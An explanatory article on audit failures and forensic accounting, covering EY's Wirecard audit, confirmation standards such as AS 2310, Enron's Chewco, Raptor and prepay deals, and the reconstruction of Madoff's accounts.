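Rödl & Partner worked on the principle "not documented, not done", so it would have missed any checks that EY made but did not write down. It also said expressly that it was not judging whether the audits as a whole had been proper. In its final report, presented on 22 June 2021 according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021), the Bundestag committee went further and concluded that EY had "seriously neglected" essential audit procedures. According to an English translation published by European Investors, the committee based this conclusion mainly on the Wambach report. The evidence on the trustee letters supports harsh criticism, but the verdict of serious neglect is the committee's own.

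Germany's audit regulator, APAS, told prosecutors that EY may have acted criminally, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. APAS later found, in April 2023, that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard. It fined the firm €500,000, fined several individual auditors, and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY could keep its existing clients. The ban was the heavier penalty, because €500,000 is small compared with a large audit firm's fees.

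The lawsuits involve far larger sums. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has sued EY in Stuttgart for about €1.5 billion. Thousands of shareholders have also sought compensation. In February 2025 a Bavarian court held that their claims against EY did not belong in the collective proceedings over Wirecard, though the decision was open to appeal. Shareholders had no contract with the auditor, so under German law they generally have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

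In a separate case, the Munich Regional Court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated its assets. BTW Media notes that the court did not need to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged or whether the partner business was wholly invented. A court can therefore find that the money was missing without deciding who wrote the false letters or whether the auditor should have noticed.

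### What the rules require now

Auditors in most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national rules based on them. ISA 505, the standard on confirmations, has applied to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2009. It already required auditors to keep control of their requests, question unreliable replies and look for other evidence when nobody answered. EY worked under German standards, but the idea that a reply should come directly from an independent party was not new in 2016. ISA 505 explains how to carry out a confirmation but leaves a gap, because it does not require one for every bank balance. A related standard requires auditors to consider whether they need one.

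The American rules are now stricter. AS 2310, which the PCAOB adopted in September 2023, applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by third parties, the auditor must either use confirmation or look directly at information kept by a knowledgeable external source. Because the standard allows this alternative and lets the auditor select individual items, *Confirmation Letter Current PCAOB and GAAS Requirements* (Gadzhieva, 2026) overstates the requirement when it describes confirmation of "all cash" as mandatory. The standard changes little in everyday practice, because most American auditors already confirmed cash before the rule required it, as Thomson Reuters reported.

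Wirecard's accounts would never have come under this standard, but they are a useful test of it:

| What happened at Wirecard | What AS 2310 says |
|---|---|
| The trustee's letters were not addressed to EY | The reply must come directly to the auditor |
| Contact details varied from letter to letter | A reply from an unexpected address may mean that someone intercepted it |
| The trustee's signatory also worked for a partner | The auditor should consider what he knows about a respondent's bias |
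| Marsalek's memos replaced missing replies | The auditor needs other relevant and reliable evidence |
| EY asked the trustee instead of the bank | The source must be knowledgeable and external, but need not be a bank |
| Apparent bank confirmations were false | The auditor must assess reliability, but no step guarantees that he will spot a good forgery |

The last two rows matter most. A trustee is external and ought to know the balance, so an auditor with no reason to distrust Citadelle could argue that its letter satisfied the standard. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the substance of a company's arrangements with third parties. A careful auditor would conclude from this that he should ask the bank, but he would have to draw that conclusion himself. If the trustee is lying, the auditor can carry out the exchange of letters perfectly and still receive a false confirmation.

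The revised ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, which means the 2027 accounts for companies that report by calendar year. It puts more weight on professional scepticism, clarifies what auditors must do when they suspect fraud, and requires auditors of listed companies to report the fraud risks that mattered most in the audit. These changes might have helped with PayEasy, where the warning signs were in EY's own files but nobody considered them together, though they give auditors no new way to test a bank's letter.

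### First Brands and the second sale of a debt

Suppose the café is real and owes the joinery €1,800, due in thirty days. The joinery's owner needs money now, so he sells the debt to a finance company for €1,750, and the next day he sells it again to a second finance company. Each buyer writes to the café to ask whether it owes €1,800. The café truthfully answers yes both times, and both buyers believe the money is theirs.

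The confirmation worked as intended. It tested whether the debt exists, and it does. But the buyers needed to know who owned the right to collect it, and the café may not know that.

Lenders have raised this possibility about First Brands, an American maker of car parts. It raised billions of dollars, partly by selling or borrowing against its receivables, the money its customers owed it, and filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Its advisers said at the time that they were investigating whether it had sold the same receivables more than once. Raistone, one of its finance partners, told the court that as much as $2.3 billion had "simply vanished". In January 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. Patrick James has denied wrongdoing, and the charges remain allegations unless proved in court.

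If the allegations are right, First Brands is a different problem from Wirecard. Its customers included large, well-known retailers that could easily confirm a genuine invoice. A lender could have carried out all six steps correctly and confirmed that the retailer owed the money without learning whether First Brands had already pledged the invoice to another lender. Under AS 2310, a confirmation can also test rights, including whether a company has pledged an asset to someone else, but the auditor or lender has to ask someone who knows. Here that would be the other finance companies, which First Brands would have had to identify. A lender can get some protection by searching public registers of secured loans and by having customers pay into an account that it controls. If two lenders ask the same retailer to redirect its payment, the retailer will at least notice that something is wrong.

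## Judging whether Enron's real transactions meant what the accounts said

In December 1997 Barclays Bank advanced $11.4 million to two companies named Big River and Little River. Barclays could have confirmed the payment to any auditor, and signed agreements supported it. But the bank wanted to treat the money as a loan, while Enron needed it to be an outsider's investment. The agreements suited both because they used the terms "certificates" and "yield" where a loan agreement would have used "notes" and "interest".

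An auditor could have traced most of Enron's entries to documents, because the contracts, partnerships and bank transfers existed. The hard part was judging who controlled a partnership, who would lose money if an investment failed, and what a contract was worth.

Much of the evidence comes from the *Report of Investigation* (2002), usually called the Powers report, by a committee of three Enron directors: William Powers, Raymond Troubh and Herbert Winokur. Powers, a law school dean, joined the board only after the scandal broke, as did Troubh. The committee's lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people in about three months. They could not compel anyone to talk, and several of the main participants refused to answer most questions. The committee studied only Enron's deals with partnerships that its own employees ran, so the report's figures leave out a good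 deal.

### Ten years of profit on the first day

A supplier normally records its profit as it delivers the goods. Under mark-to-market accounting, it records a contract at its current value and immediately counts any change in that value as profit or loss. This can be the more honest method, because a supplier with a bad contract has to show the whole loss at once. It works well for a share that trades every day, since anyone can look up the price, but it causes problems when nobody quotes a price.

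Suppose a small gas dealer agrees to supply a brickworks with 100,000 units of gas a year for ten years at $5.00 a unit. Traders quote prices for the next three years, and the dealer can buy at $4.80. For years four to ten there are no quotes, so he has to assume a price. The series of prices he expects is called a price curve. He works out each year's profit and discounts it at 8% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less today:

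value today = sum over the ten years of (5.00 − expected price) × 100,000 ÷ 1.08^year

| Assumed price in years 4 to 10 | Profit in each of those years | Profit recorded on signing |
|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| $4.80 | $20,000 | $134,000 |
| $4.40 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

The contract is the same in every row, and so is the $20,000 in cash that the dealer will earn in the first year. An auditor who vouches the $300,000 will find a genuine contract with the right quantity, term and price. He could write to the brickworks, which would confirm all of it, but he still wouldn't know whether gas will cost $4.40 in year eight.

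The method also makes it hard to report the same profit year after year. If the dealer used the middle row and prices turn out as he expected, the contract will add only about $11,000 to his profit over the following twelve months. To report another $134,000, he must sign another contract of the same size or find a reason to assume cheaper gas.

Enron used mark-to-market accounting for energy contracts and for its "merchant investments", or stakes in other businesses. In one case described in the Powers report, the gain also depended on a judgement about whether Enron controlled another company. In 1999 Enron owned 65% of a company that was building a power plant at Cuiabá in Brazil, and an Enron subsidiary had a contract to supply the gas. As long as Enron controlled the power company, the contract was in effect a deal with itself, and it could not record the expected profit. In September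 Enron sold a 13% stake for $11.3 million to LJM1, a partnership managed by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Enron then judged that it no longer controlled the power company, and it recorded $65 million of mark-to-market income from the gas contract by the end of the year.

The stake gave LJM1 the right to appoint a director, but according to the Enron employee who later negotiated the buyback, LJM1 never appointed one. The plant ran into serious technical and environmental problems, which probably reduced the value of the stake. Yet in August 2001 Enron bought it back for $14.4 million, which gave LJM1 the highest return its contract allowed. The sale, the payment and the gas contract were all real, but it is doubtful that the sale transferred any control.

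### The 3% rule

A company that controls another business normally has to consolidate it, which means adding all its assets and debts to the company's own balance sheet. American accounting rules at the time made an exception for special purpose entities. A company could leave one off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

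Suppose an entity buys a building for $100 million. It can borrow $97 million as long as an outsider puts in $3 million that he could lose. If a bank promises to refund him, or the sponsoring company guarantees his return, his money isn't at risk and doesn't count toward the 3%. The 3% was a minimum set by the SEC's staff, who said some entities needed more.

Deciding who controlled a partnership was more openly a matter of judgement than deciding whether somebody had invested 3%, because control depended under the rules on the different investors' rights rather than on who ran the business from day to day. The Powers committee examined whether Fastow controlled LJM1 and the larger partnership that followed it, LJM2, and concluded that the accounting standards gave no clear answer. He managed both, but the other investors had to approve certain decisions, and in LJM2 they could vote him out.

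### Chewco

Enron's first partnership of this kind did not meet even the numerical test. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had set up an investment partnership, JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares, and CalPERS $250 million in cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not have to consolidate it.

In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a second, bigger partnership and arranged to buy out its share of the first for $383 million. Without a new partner, JEDI's debts would have landed on Enron's balance sheet. Fastow's department created one and named it Chewco, after Chewbacca in *Star Wars*. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, managed it. They looked for outside investors and found none, so by the end of December Chewco's money came from these sources:

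| Source | Amount | What protected the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays | $240 million | Enron's guarantee |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | Nothing; JEDI was lending to its own new partner |
| Barclays, through Big River and Little River | $11.4 million | $6.6 million in cash |
| Kopper and his associate William Dodson | $0.125 million | Nothing |

The total was about $383.5 million, so the rule required

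3% × $383.5 million ≈ $11.5 million

The last two rows of the table add up to that amount, which is hardly a coincidence. But Barclays wanted security for its $11.4 million and insisted on reserve accounts holding $6.6 million. JEDI had just sold an oil and gas business, and on 30 December it wired the money to Barclays out of Chewco's share of the proceeds. Even if the rest of Barclays' advance counted as equity, the money at risk was only

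$11.5 million − $6.6 million = $4.9 million ≈ 1.3%

If Barclays' money was a loan, as the bank wanted to treat it, the only equity was the $125,000 from Kopper and Dodson, or about 0.03%, and most of that came from an Enron employee.

Nobody had to discover a secret bank account to see this. An Enron officer and Kopper had both signed a letter that gave the exact sums for the reserve accounts. When the board asked about Chewco in late October 2001, after press reports, Enron's accountants and lawyers found the papers and showed them to Arthur Andersen, its auditor. On 8 November Enron (2001) announced in a stock exchange filing that Chewco and JEDI should have been in its accounts since November 1997. The correction for these two entities came to:

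| Year | Net income as first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

Enron lost about 15% of the profit it had reported over the four years. The full restatement was larger because Enron also consolidated a subsidiary of LJM1. Enron had kept debt worth more than a hundred times the $6.6 million shortfall off its balance sheet.

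It is less clear who was to blame. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had known about the $11.4 million from a large bank but not about the cash securing it. Andersen's working papers show that it had traced JEDI's $16.6 million payment to Chewco, part of which funded the reserve accounts, into JEDI's records. If nobody showed Andersen the letter, its file was incomplete, and Chewco was partly a case of concealment. Even so, when a bank puts up nearly all the "equity" in a deal, an auditor should ask what security the bank has. The committee could not establish whether Enron's staff had been careless or had put their own interests first, but it noted that Enron itself had every reason to meet the 3% requirement.

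Meeting the rule would still have moved little risk to outsiders. If the $383 million stake had lost a fifth of its value, or about $77 million, outside investors would have lost only the $11.5 million they had at risk. The remaining $65 million or so would have fallen on the lenders, but Enron had guaranteed the largest loan, and the other lender was Enron's own partnership. An auditor could have confirmed that both conditions were met and still signed accounts that gave a poor idea of how much Enron could lose.

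Enron also recorded income from JEDI early by renaming a fee. JEDI owed Enron a yearly management fee, which Enron could record only as it did the work. In March 1998 the two sides renamed 80% of the fee a "required payment". The amount stayed the same, but Enron discounted the payments due until 2003, much as the gas dealer did, and recorded $25.7 million of income immediately. The committee doubted that Enron had already provided the five years of management services the payments covered.

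Enron also recorded part of JEDI's gains on Enron shares as income, although accounting rules generally bar a company from treating a rise in its own share price that way. These gains included $126 million for the first quarter of 2000, according to Andersen's papers. A year later the shares fell, and Enron's portion of the loss was about $90 million. Enron did not record this loss, after Andersen reportedly advised that it need not do so because it was no longer recording gains.

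Enron's treasurer had suggested buying out Kopper and Dodson for a profit of $1 million, but they received about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment. In September 2001 Enron paid another $2.6 million towards Chewco's taxes, although its own lawyer had advised that Enron owed nothing.

### Assets that came back

A joinery that sells its chairs but privately promises to buy them back has really taken out a loan. Some of Enron's sales to Fastow's partnerships may have been similar. Shortly before the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to LJM1 and LJM2. It later bought back five of them, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

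The committee found some evidence that, in three of these deals, Enron's staff had agreed beforehand to protect the partnerships against loss, though no such agreement was in the contracts. It also accepted that some of the repurchases had plausible innocent reasons. A company may sell a stake in good faith and want it back when its plans change. But five repurchases out of seven sales is a lot, and a buyer who never loses money probably isn't carrying much risk. An auditor checking the December accounts could have found a signed contract and a payment for each sale. The repurchases did not come until the following year or later, so the auditor would have had to ask about them or go back to the old file when they appeared.

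### Why a hedge backed by Enron's own shares fails

A hedge is a contract that makes up for a loss somewhere else. A company that owns a risky investment can pay a bank to cover any fall in the investment's value. If the investment loses $40 million, the bank pays the company $40 million.

Enron had good reason to want protection against a fall in the price of its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. It had paid $10 million for them in March 1998, at $1.85 each, and the price reached $69 on the day the company went public in April 1999. Enron had promised not to sell before the end of the year, and under mark-to-market accounting every fall in the price would reduce its reported profit. The stake was so large and hard to sell that outside protection would have been impossible to find or far too expensive. Fastow proposed that an entity belonging to LJM1 provide the hedge,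 with Enron's own shares as its main asset.

In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with four entities known as the Raptors. Suppose an entity promises to cover any loss on an Enron investment, and all it owns is $60 million of Enron shares:

| Fall in the investment | Enron's share price | The entity can pay | Loss left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Unchanged | $40 million | None |
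| $40 million | Halves | $30 million | $10 million |
| $80 million | Halves | $30 million | $50 million |

A solvent outside bank would have paid in full in all three cases. The entity can pay in full only while Enron's shares hold their value, and they were likely to fall just when Enron's investments were doing badly. Even in the first row, Enron gets no real protection, because it had supplied the entity's shares. Its income statement shows no loss, but its shareholders have paid for the loss with $40 million of Enron stock.

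The first Raptor, a company called Talon, received $30 million from LJM2 and Enron shares and rights to shares with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron transferred them at a discount of about 35%. Enron then treated the $187 million discount and LJM2's $30 million as a $217 million cushion against losses. In October 2000, with Talon under strain, Enron promised to make up the difference if the share price fell below $81. This partly lifted the restriction that had justified the discount, and it meant Enron was guaranteeing the value of assets that were supposed to protect it from losses.

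LJM2 put $30 million into Talon as the outside equity required by the 3% rule. Enron then paid Talon $41 million for a put option on Enron's own shares, a bet that their price would collapse. Before Talon entered into any hedges, it paid LJM2 $41 million. LJM2 had recovered its money and made $11 million, though on paper it still had $30 million at stake. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that their return did not depend on how the hedges turned out.

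An outside party with something to lose might also have objected to the dates. Enron and Talon agreed many of their hedges around the middle of September 2000 but dated them 3 August. One hedge covered a stake in the technology company Avici Systems, whose shares closed at a record $162.50 on 3 August but had fallen to $95.50 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million in its third-quarter accounts. Using a single date seems to have had an administrative purpose, since it saved recalculating the 3% for each hedge, but the committee found no direct evidence of why Enron chose 3 August. Enron's documents were generally sound, but anyone who relied on this date would have been misled.

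Raptor III was more fragile still. It was meant to hedge Enron's investment in The New Power Company, and its only substantial asset was about 24 million shares in the same company. Enron transferred them at a price of $10.75 in September 2000, a week or so before the company went public at $21. The entity then promised to cover any fall below $21 on 18 million shares, which let Enron record a gain of about $370 million. By the middle of November the price was under $10. At $10 the position was roughly:

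assets: 24 million × $10 = $240 million

owed on the hedge: 18 million × ($21 − $10) = $198 million

The entity also owed Enron $259 million for the shares, but Enron left out this debt when it calculated whether the entity could pay. With the debt included, the entity owed $457 million and had little more than half that amount.

By the end of 2000 the Raptors together owed Enron slightly more than $500 million. Enron first let the stronger ones guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days, which carried it past the year-end. In March 2001 the shortfall reached $504 million. Enron added more rights to its own shares and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. Its share price kept falling, and in September it closed all four entities. (Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had warned Kenneth Lay about them in August.) The Powers committee worked out what they had contributed to pre-tax earnings:

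| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2000 | $364 million | $295 million |
| Fourth, 2000 | $286 million | −$176 million |
| First, 2001 | $536 million | $281 million |
| Second, 2001 | $530 million | $490 million |
| Third, 2001 | −$210 million | −$461 million |
| Total | $1,506 million | $429 million |

These figures leave out the $710 million charge Enron took when it closed the Raptors. They also assume that Enron would have done nothing else to limit its losses, which the committee acknowledged it could not know.

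The Raptors also led to a simpler mistake. Enron had given them shares and rights to shares in return for $1 billion of promissory notes, and it recorded the notes as an asset and increased shareholders' equity by the same amount. The entries balanced, but a company that issues shares for a promise of payment is no richer until it is paid, so Enron should have deducted the notes from equity. Correcting this mistake accounted for most of the $1.2 billion reduction in equity that Enron announced in October 2001.

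The documents described the weakness of the hedges. When Enron's staff presented the first Raptor to the board's finance committee in May 2000, the corporate secretary apparently wrote on her copy: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." The directors had heard, or could have read, that the hedge would smooth the accounts without protecting the company. They also heard that Andersen was comfortable with it, and they approved it.

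### A loan recorded as cash from trading

The sceptics who compared Enron's profits with its cash were using a good test, but it depended on Enron classifying the cash correctly. A cash flow statement separates money a business earns through its operations from money it raises from lenders and shareholders. Enron used transactions called prepays to report borrowed money as cash from operations.

There is nothing wrong with an ordinary prepay. A factory that needs gas next year pays for it now, perhaps at a lower price, and takes the risk that gas will be cheaper by then. Enron's version removed that risk. Suppose Enron wants to borrow $100 million for a year at 7%:

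1. A bank pays $100 million to a shell company for gas to be delivered in a year.
2. The shell company pays Enron $100 million for the same amount of gas on the same date.
3. Enron agrees to buy that amount of gas from the bank on that date for $107 million.

The gas would travel in a circle, so nobody has to deliver any. Its price doesn't matter either, because whatever Enron loses on one contract it gains on the other. Enron receives $100 million today and pays $107 million in a year.

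| | Recorded as a loan | Recorded as trades |
|---|---|---|
| The $100 million received | Cash from financing | Cash from operations |
| The amount owed | Debt | Trading liability |

Enron's total cash and total liabilities are the same whether or not the three contracts are recorded as a loan, so checking that the books balance will not reveal the difference. Each contract is genuine, and each party would confirm its own. Only someone who reads all three together can see the loan.

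Investigators for the U.S. Senate found that Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase had lent Enron more than $8 billion through deals called prepays, which dated back to 1995 (U.S. Senate (2002)). An internal Enron memorandum of August 1997, quoted in the same evidence, said that prepays existed to help the company "meet its cash flow objectives", which is not how a gas buyer would describe a purchase. Chase and Enron usually discussed the fees as a margin over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as bankers do when they price a loan (U.S. Senate (2002), papers on Chase's deals). When Enron failed, Chase sued the insurers that had covered Enron's obligations, and they replied that the deals had been disguised loans. The insurers stood to save a lot of money if a court agreed, so the memorandum and the pricing are better evidence than their opinion.

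The banks controlled the shell companies, Mahonia and Delta, which had no employees, according to a statement at the U.S. Senate hearings in July 2002. The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's followed Enron closely and had their own reputations to protect, but they had not known the extent or nature of the prepays, according to the same statement. Rating agencies normally see more than the public does, so an ordinary shareholder was unlikely to find what they had missed.

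Enron also had to repay the prepays. It took out new ones to pay off the old, according to another statement to the U.S. Senate, so it needed more and more cash to keep its reported cash flow looking healthy.

### Were the facts public?

In January 2007, soon after Jeffrey Skilling began a 24-year prison sentence, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued in the *New Yorker* that Enron had hidden much less than people thought. His article, "Open Secrets", used the security expert Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle can be solved by getting information that somebody is withholding, whereas a mystery requires judgement about information people already have, and more information may make it worse. Prosecutors had treated Enron as a puzzle, but Gladwell thought it was a mystery. In a passage quoted in *Puzzles vs. Mysteries* (2007), he wrote that the culprit in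 a puzzle is whoever withheld the information, while in a mystery the readers may be at fault for failing to understand what they were told.

In Gladwell's view, as Econlib summarises it, Enron published what an investor needed to know, but too few investors made the effort to read it. He could point to the six Cornell students who had doubted Enron's earnings in 1998. *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron* (2007) quotes a passage describing how the students had learned to analyse companies from annual reports and regulatory filings.

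The Powers committee had reached a harsher conclusion five years earlier. It acknowledged that Enron had disclosed a lot about the partnerships, but called the disclosures "obtuse" and "fundamentally inadequate". CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee's finding that managers had put considerable effort into saying as little as possible.

The footnote on related parties in Enron's annual report for 2000 is a fair test of both views because it covered the Raptors. Enron also described them in its proxy statement, which it sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

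| What an investor needed to know | What Enron published for 2000 |
|---|---|
| Who was on the other side? | The footnote mentioned a "senior officer of Enron"; the proxy statement named Fastow |
| What did Enron put into the Raptors? | The footnote described it in some detail; the proxy statement mentioned Enron's own shares |
| How much did the hedges bring in? | About $500 million of revenue, according to the footnote |
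| Did LJM2 still have money at risk? | The proxy statement gave its investment but left out the $82 million it had already received from two Raptors |
| How much did Fastow earn? | No amount |

A patient reader could have learned a lot from this footnote without any internal documents. Enron's net income for the year was $979 million, so $500 million of revenue from these hedges was important. It came from entities that held Enron's shares, in deals with a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer. The reader could then have asked what would happen if the shares and the investments lost value at the same time. This is a strong point for Gladwell. It would have been sensible to sell the shares because of what the footnote disclosed, or simply because it was impossible to understand.

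But the same reader could not have worked out how weak the hedges were. The proxy statement left out LJM2's early payment, which was the best evidence that no outsider was carrying the risk. Some of what Enron did publish was misleading. It told shareholders that senior officers other than Fastow had negotiated the LJM2 deals at arm's length, meaning as strangers would. The committee found no apparent factual basis for Enron's claims of this kind. The proxy statement also reported that LJM2 had sold investments to Enron for about $76 million, but it didn't mention that Enron had sold the same assets to LJM2 the year before, which readers needed to know to make sense of the sale.

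At least some of the obscurity was deliberate. SEC rules required Enron to state the amount of Fastow's interest "where practicable". In 2000 its lawyers reasoned that the amount was not yet certain because most of the deals were still open. By the following year the Rhythms deal had closed, so they argued instead that the previous proxy statement had already dealt with it. An Enron lawyer wrote to Fastow that it was perhaps "fortuitous" that the deal had fallen across two years, and that the decision not to disclose the amount was a close call. In November 2001 Enron revealed that Fastow had received more than $30 million from the two partnerships.

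The footnote is also the most favourable case for Gladwell, because it at least covered the deals in question. Nobody could have learned from it about the cash behind Chewco's equity or the circle of contracts in a prepay. The *New York Times* columnist Joe Nocera gave the broadband business as another example. In his reply to Gladwell, excerpted in Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007), he wrote that Skilling had left out scripted remarks about the business's troubles on a conference call, and that investors could not have discovered the truth from the accounts however closely they read them.

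## Reconstructing the accounts after a collapse

Anyone who doubted Madoff, Enron or Wirecard before the collapse had to work with what the company published or handed over. After a bankruptcy, a trustee or administrator takes control of the company's computers and files, and can get bank records that nobody at the company has altered. Forensic accountants can then rebuild the accounts from the beginning, though much of the money is usually gone by then.

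A court appointed the lawyer Irving Picard as trustee to reconstruct the accounts of Madoff's firm. His legal team hired FTI, which also compared Madoff's claimed trades with outside records for the SEC's Inspector General. In June 2011 the team hired another forensic accountant, Bruce Dubinsky. *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024) sets out his findings in almost 200 pages. He was not neutral, since the trustee's side paid him $1,350 an hour and evidence of fraud helped the trustee recover money. But many of his tests use published prices, trading volumes and market holidays, which an opponent could look up.

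### Starting with the bank

Suppose the joinery has collapsed, and its creditors suspect that the owner forged both the ledger and the documents supporting it. A forensic accountant would first get statements directly from the bank, list every payment in and out, and find out who sent or received each one. She would then compare her list with the ledger. If the ledger records a receipt that never reached the bank, the owner may have invented the sale. If money left the bank without an entry in the ledger, somebody may have stolen it.

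Madoff's firm left records on paper, microfilm and old computers. AlixPartners (2026), the trustee's claims agent, counts four terabytes of data, about 8,000 customer accounts and 16,521 claims. Specialists restored the computer that had produced the false statements so they could rerun its programs and see what these did. They could also compare different versions of the same statement. ABI's *Jury Told of Smoke And Mirrors with Accounting Statements* reports that, at the trial of the five employees, Dubinsky told jurors about trades that "magically" moved from one version to another.

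Madoff's computer systems were themselves evidence of the fraud. The firm's real trading business had about 80 connections for handling orders and settling trades. The investment business, which claimed to trade billions of dollars' worth of shares, had an internet connection and a site for transferring files, but no link to an exchange or to DTC.

FTI then matched the cash entries on customers' statements to bank records. Collura (2025), who led this work, called an entry "reconciled" when it agreed with a bank record or another source. Dubinsky's team checked random samples of FTI's data against the original microfilm and bank statements.

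Madoff's bank records went back only to December 1998. For earlier years, the accountants had to rely largely on statements that the fraudsters had printed. This was fairly reasonable. In the federal appeals court ruling *In Re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*, Jacobs (2011) wrote that the customers' deposits and withdrawals were the only accurate entries. A client who had sent in $50,000 would have complained if her statement showed $40,000, but she couldn't tell whether Madoff had bought the Intel shares listed below it.

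### Trades that could not have happened

Dubinsky compared the split-strike trades on the statements with market data for January 2000 to November 2008:

| Test | What he found |
|---|---|
| More shares than the whole market traded that day | 912 cases, on 105 days |
| More options than the whole market traded that day | 71.1% of 1,388 distinct transactions |
| Share price outside the day's range | 99,972 entries, from 496 distinct trades |
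| Option price outside the day's range | 34,501 entries, from 49 different options |
| Settlement on a weekend | 7,736 trades |
| Settlement on a market holiday | 37 trades |

The largest numbers are less damning than they look, because the firm would invent one trade and divide it among thousands of accounts. It chose an impossible share price 496 times, not 99,972 times. Of the 7,736 weekend settlements, 7,464 fell on Saturday, 8 January 2000, with two in each of 3,732 accounts, which looks like a single mistake about a date. An honest firm can also print a wrong date or price, but it then has to send out corrections, and Dubinsky found none for the impossible prices. Of the 37 holiday settlements, 27 fell on 11 June 2004, when the markets closed for Ronald Reagan's funeral, a closure that a forger using an ordinary holiday calendar would have missed.

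Most of the invented prices were possible because Madoff's staff took them from historical data. *Expert Report of Dr. Steve Pomerantz* (Pomerantz, 2025) found that only 149 of 12,580 share trades in one account, or 1.2%, were priced outside the day's range. An investor who checked ten of those trades at random would have had about an 89% chance of finding no price outside the range.

Prices inside the range were still suspiciously good. Dubinsky compared them with each day's average price, weighted by the number of shares traded at each price. By share volume, 83% of the purchases were below the average and 72% of the sales were above it, compared with 51% and 48% for the firm's real trading business. Dubinsky acknowledges that if the trades were real, results like these could also point to front-running, the alternative that Markopolos could not rule out from the returns.

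The firm's own files let the accountants test explanations that had remained open before the collapse. One was that Madoff had traded in Europe. For shares that also traded in London and Frankfurt, Dubinsky added those exchanges' volumes to the American figures, and Madoff's claimed trades still exceeded the total. Another was that Madoff had bought options privately from banks. Such deals normally need a standard contract, and the firm had these contracts for its own trading but none for its clients' options. The accountants also found that the clients' statements listed far more Treasury bills than the firm owned.

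Before the 1990s, Madoff had claimed to use a different strategy, convertible arbitrage. It involves buying bonds or preferred shares that can be exchanged for a company's ordinary shares, while selling the ordinary shares short. The records of this strategy contained errors that real trading would be unlikely to produce. One client's statement showed a purchase of 761 preferred shares in the insurer Aetna with a trade date of 23 June 1980, but according to the published price record, nobody traded that security on the open market that day.

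Another mistake concerned part of a share. In 1982 an account supposedly held 12,678 preferred shares in Textron, each exchangeable for 1.1 ordinary shares:

12,678 × 1.1 = 13,945.8

A company pays cash for the leftover 0.8 of a share at the price on the day of the exchange. On that day, 30 June, an ordinary share cost $18.88, so the client should have received $15.10. But the ledger recorded a payment of $18.90 on 7 May, more than seven weeks before anyone could have known the right amount. The client gained $3.80, so he had little reason to complain.

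### The account that paid everyone

The investment business ran mainly through one account at JPMorgan Chase, which investigators call the 703 account after the last three digits of its number. If Madoff had been trading for his clients, money would have left the account when he bought shares and come in when he sold them or they paid dividends. Dubinsky found no money coming in from the claimed trading. Between December 1998 and December 2008, customers supplied 97% of the cash added to the account, and the rest included money returning from overnight deposits.

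A client who withdrew $100,000 of "profit" was therefore receiving other clients' deposits. The money in the account earned some interest, but not from the strategies the client was supposedly paying for. Dubinsky also looked for outside loans or income from the firm's real trading that could have funded the withdrawals. He found none except during a cash shortage in 2005 and 2006 and in the firm's last days in December 2008.

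During that shortage, clients asked for far more money than they paid in. JPMorgan lent the firm $95 million in November 2005 and $50 million in January 2006, secured partly by bonds borrowed from a long-standing client. The trading business paid about $262 million more directly to withdrawing clients. By June 2006 the crisis had passed, and the firm repaid both the bank and the trading business with money from the investment business. Madoff had to borrow because he had no shares to sell, whereas a manager who held billions of dollars in shares could have sold some to pay his clients.

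Normally the money flowed the other way. From 1999 to 2008 about $800 million of clients' money went into the trading business, where the firm recorded it as trading revenue or commissions. Some of it went through the London office, as part of the transfers that made the firm seem to be earning commissions. From 2000 to September 2008 this money made up more than half of the revenue that the firm reported to regulators:

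$715 million ÷ $1,288 million ≈ 56%

By Dubinsky's account, the trading business would have been losing money since at least mid-2002 without these payments.

### Cash in minus cash out

According to FA Magazine, clients lost at least $17 billion that they had paid in, along with $48 billion in profits that had never existed. Picard could not repay all of that, so he had to decide how much each client could claim. He used the net investment method:

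claim = cash paid in − cash taken out

A client who has withdrawn at least as much as they invested has no claim. Suppose Anna invested $100,000 in 1992 and has withdrawn $150,000, while Ben invested $200,000 in 2007 and has withdrawn nothing. Anna's final statement shows $380,000 and Ben's shows $220,000, and the trustee has recovered $90,000.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid in | $100,000 | $200,000 |
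| Cash taken out | $150,000 | $0 |
| Claim under the net investment method | $0 | $200,000 |
| Payment under this method | $0 | $90,000 |
| Claim based on the final statement | $380,000 | $220,000 |
| Payment based on the final statement | $57,000 | $33,000 |

If the final statements determined the payouts, Anna would end up with $207,000 on an investment of $100,000, and Ben would get back $33,000 of his $200,000. Her share would be larger because Madoff had invented profits for her for longer.

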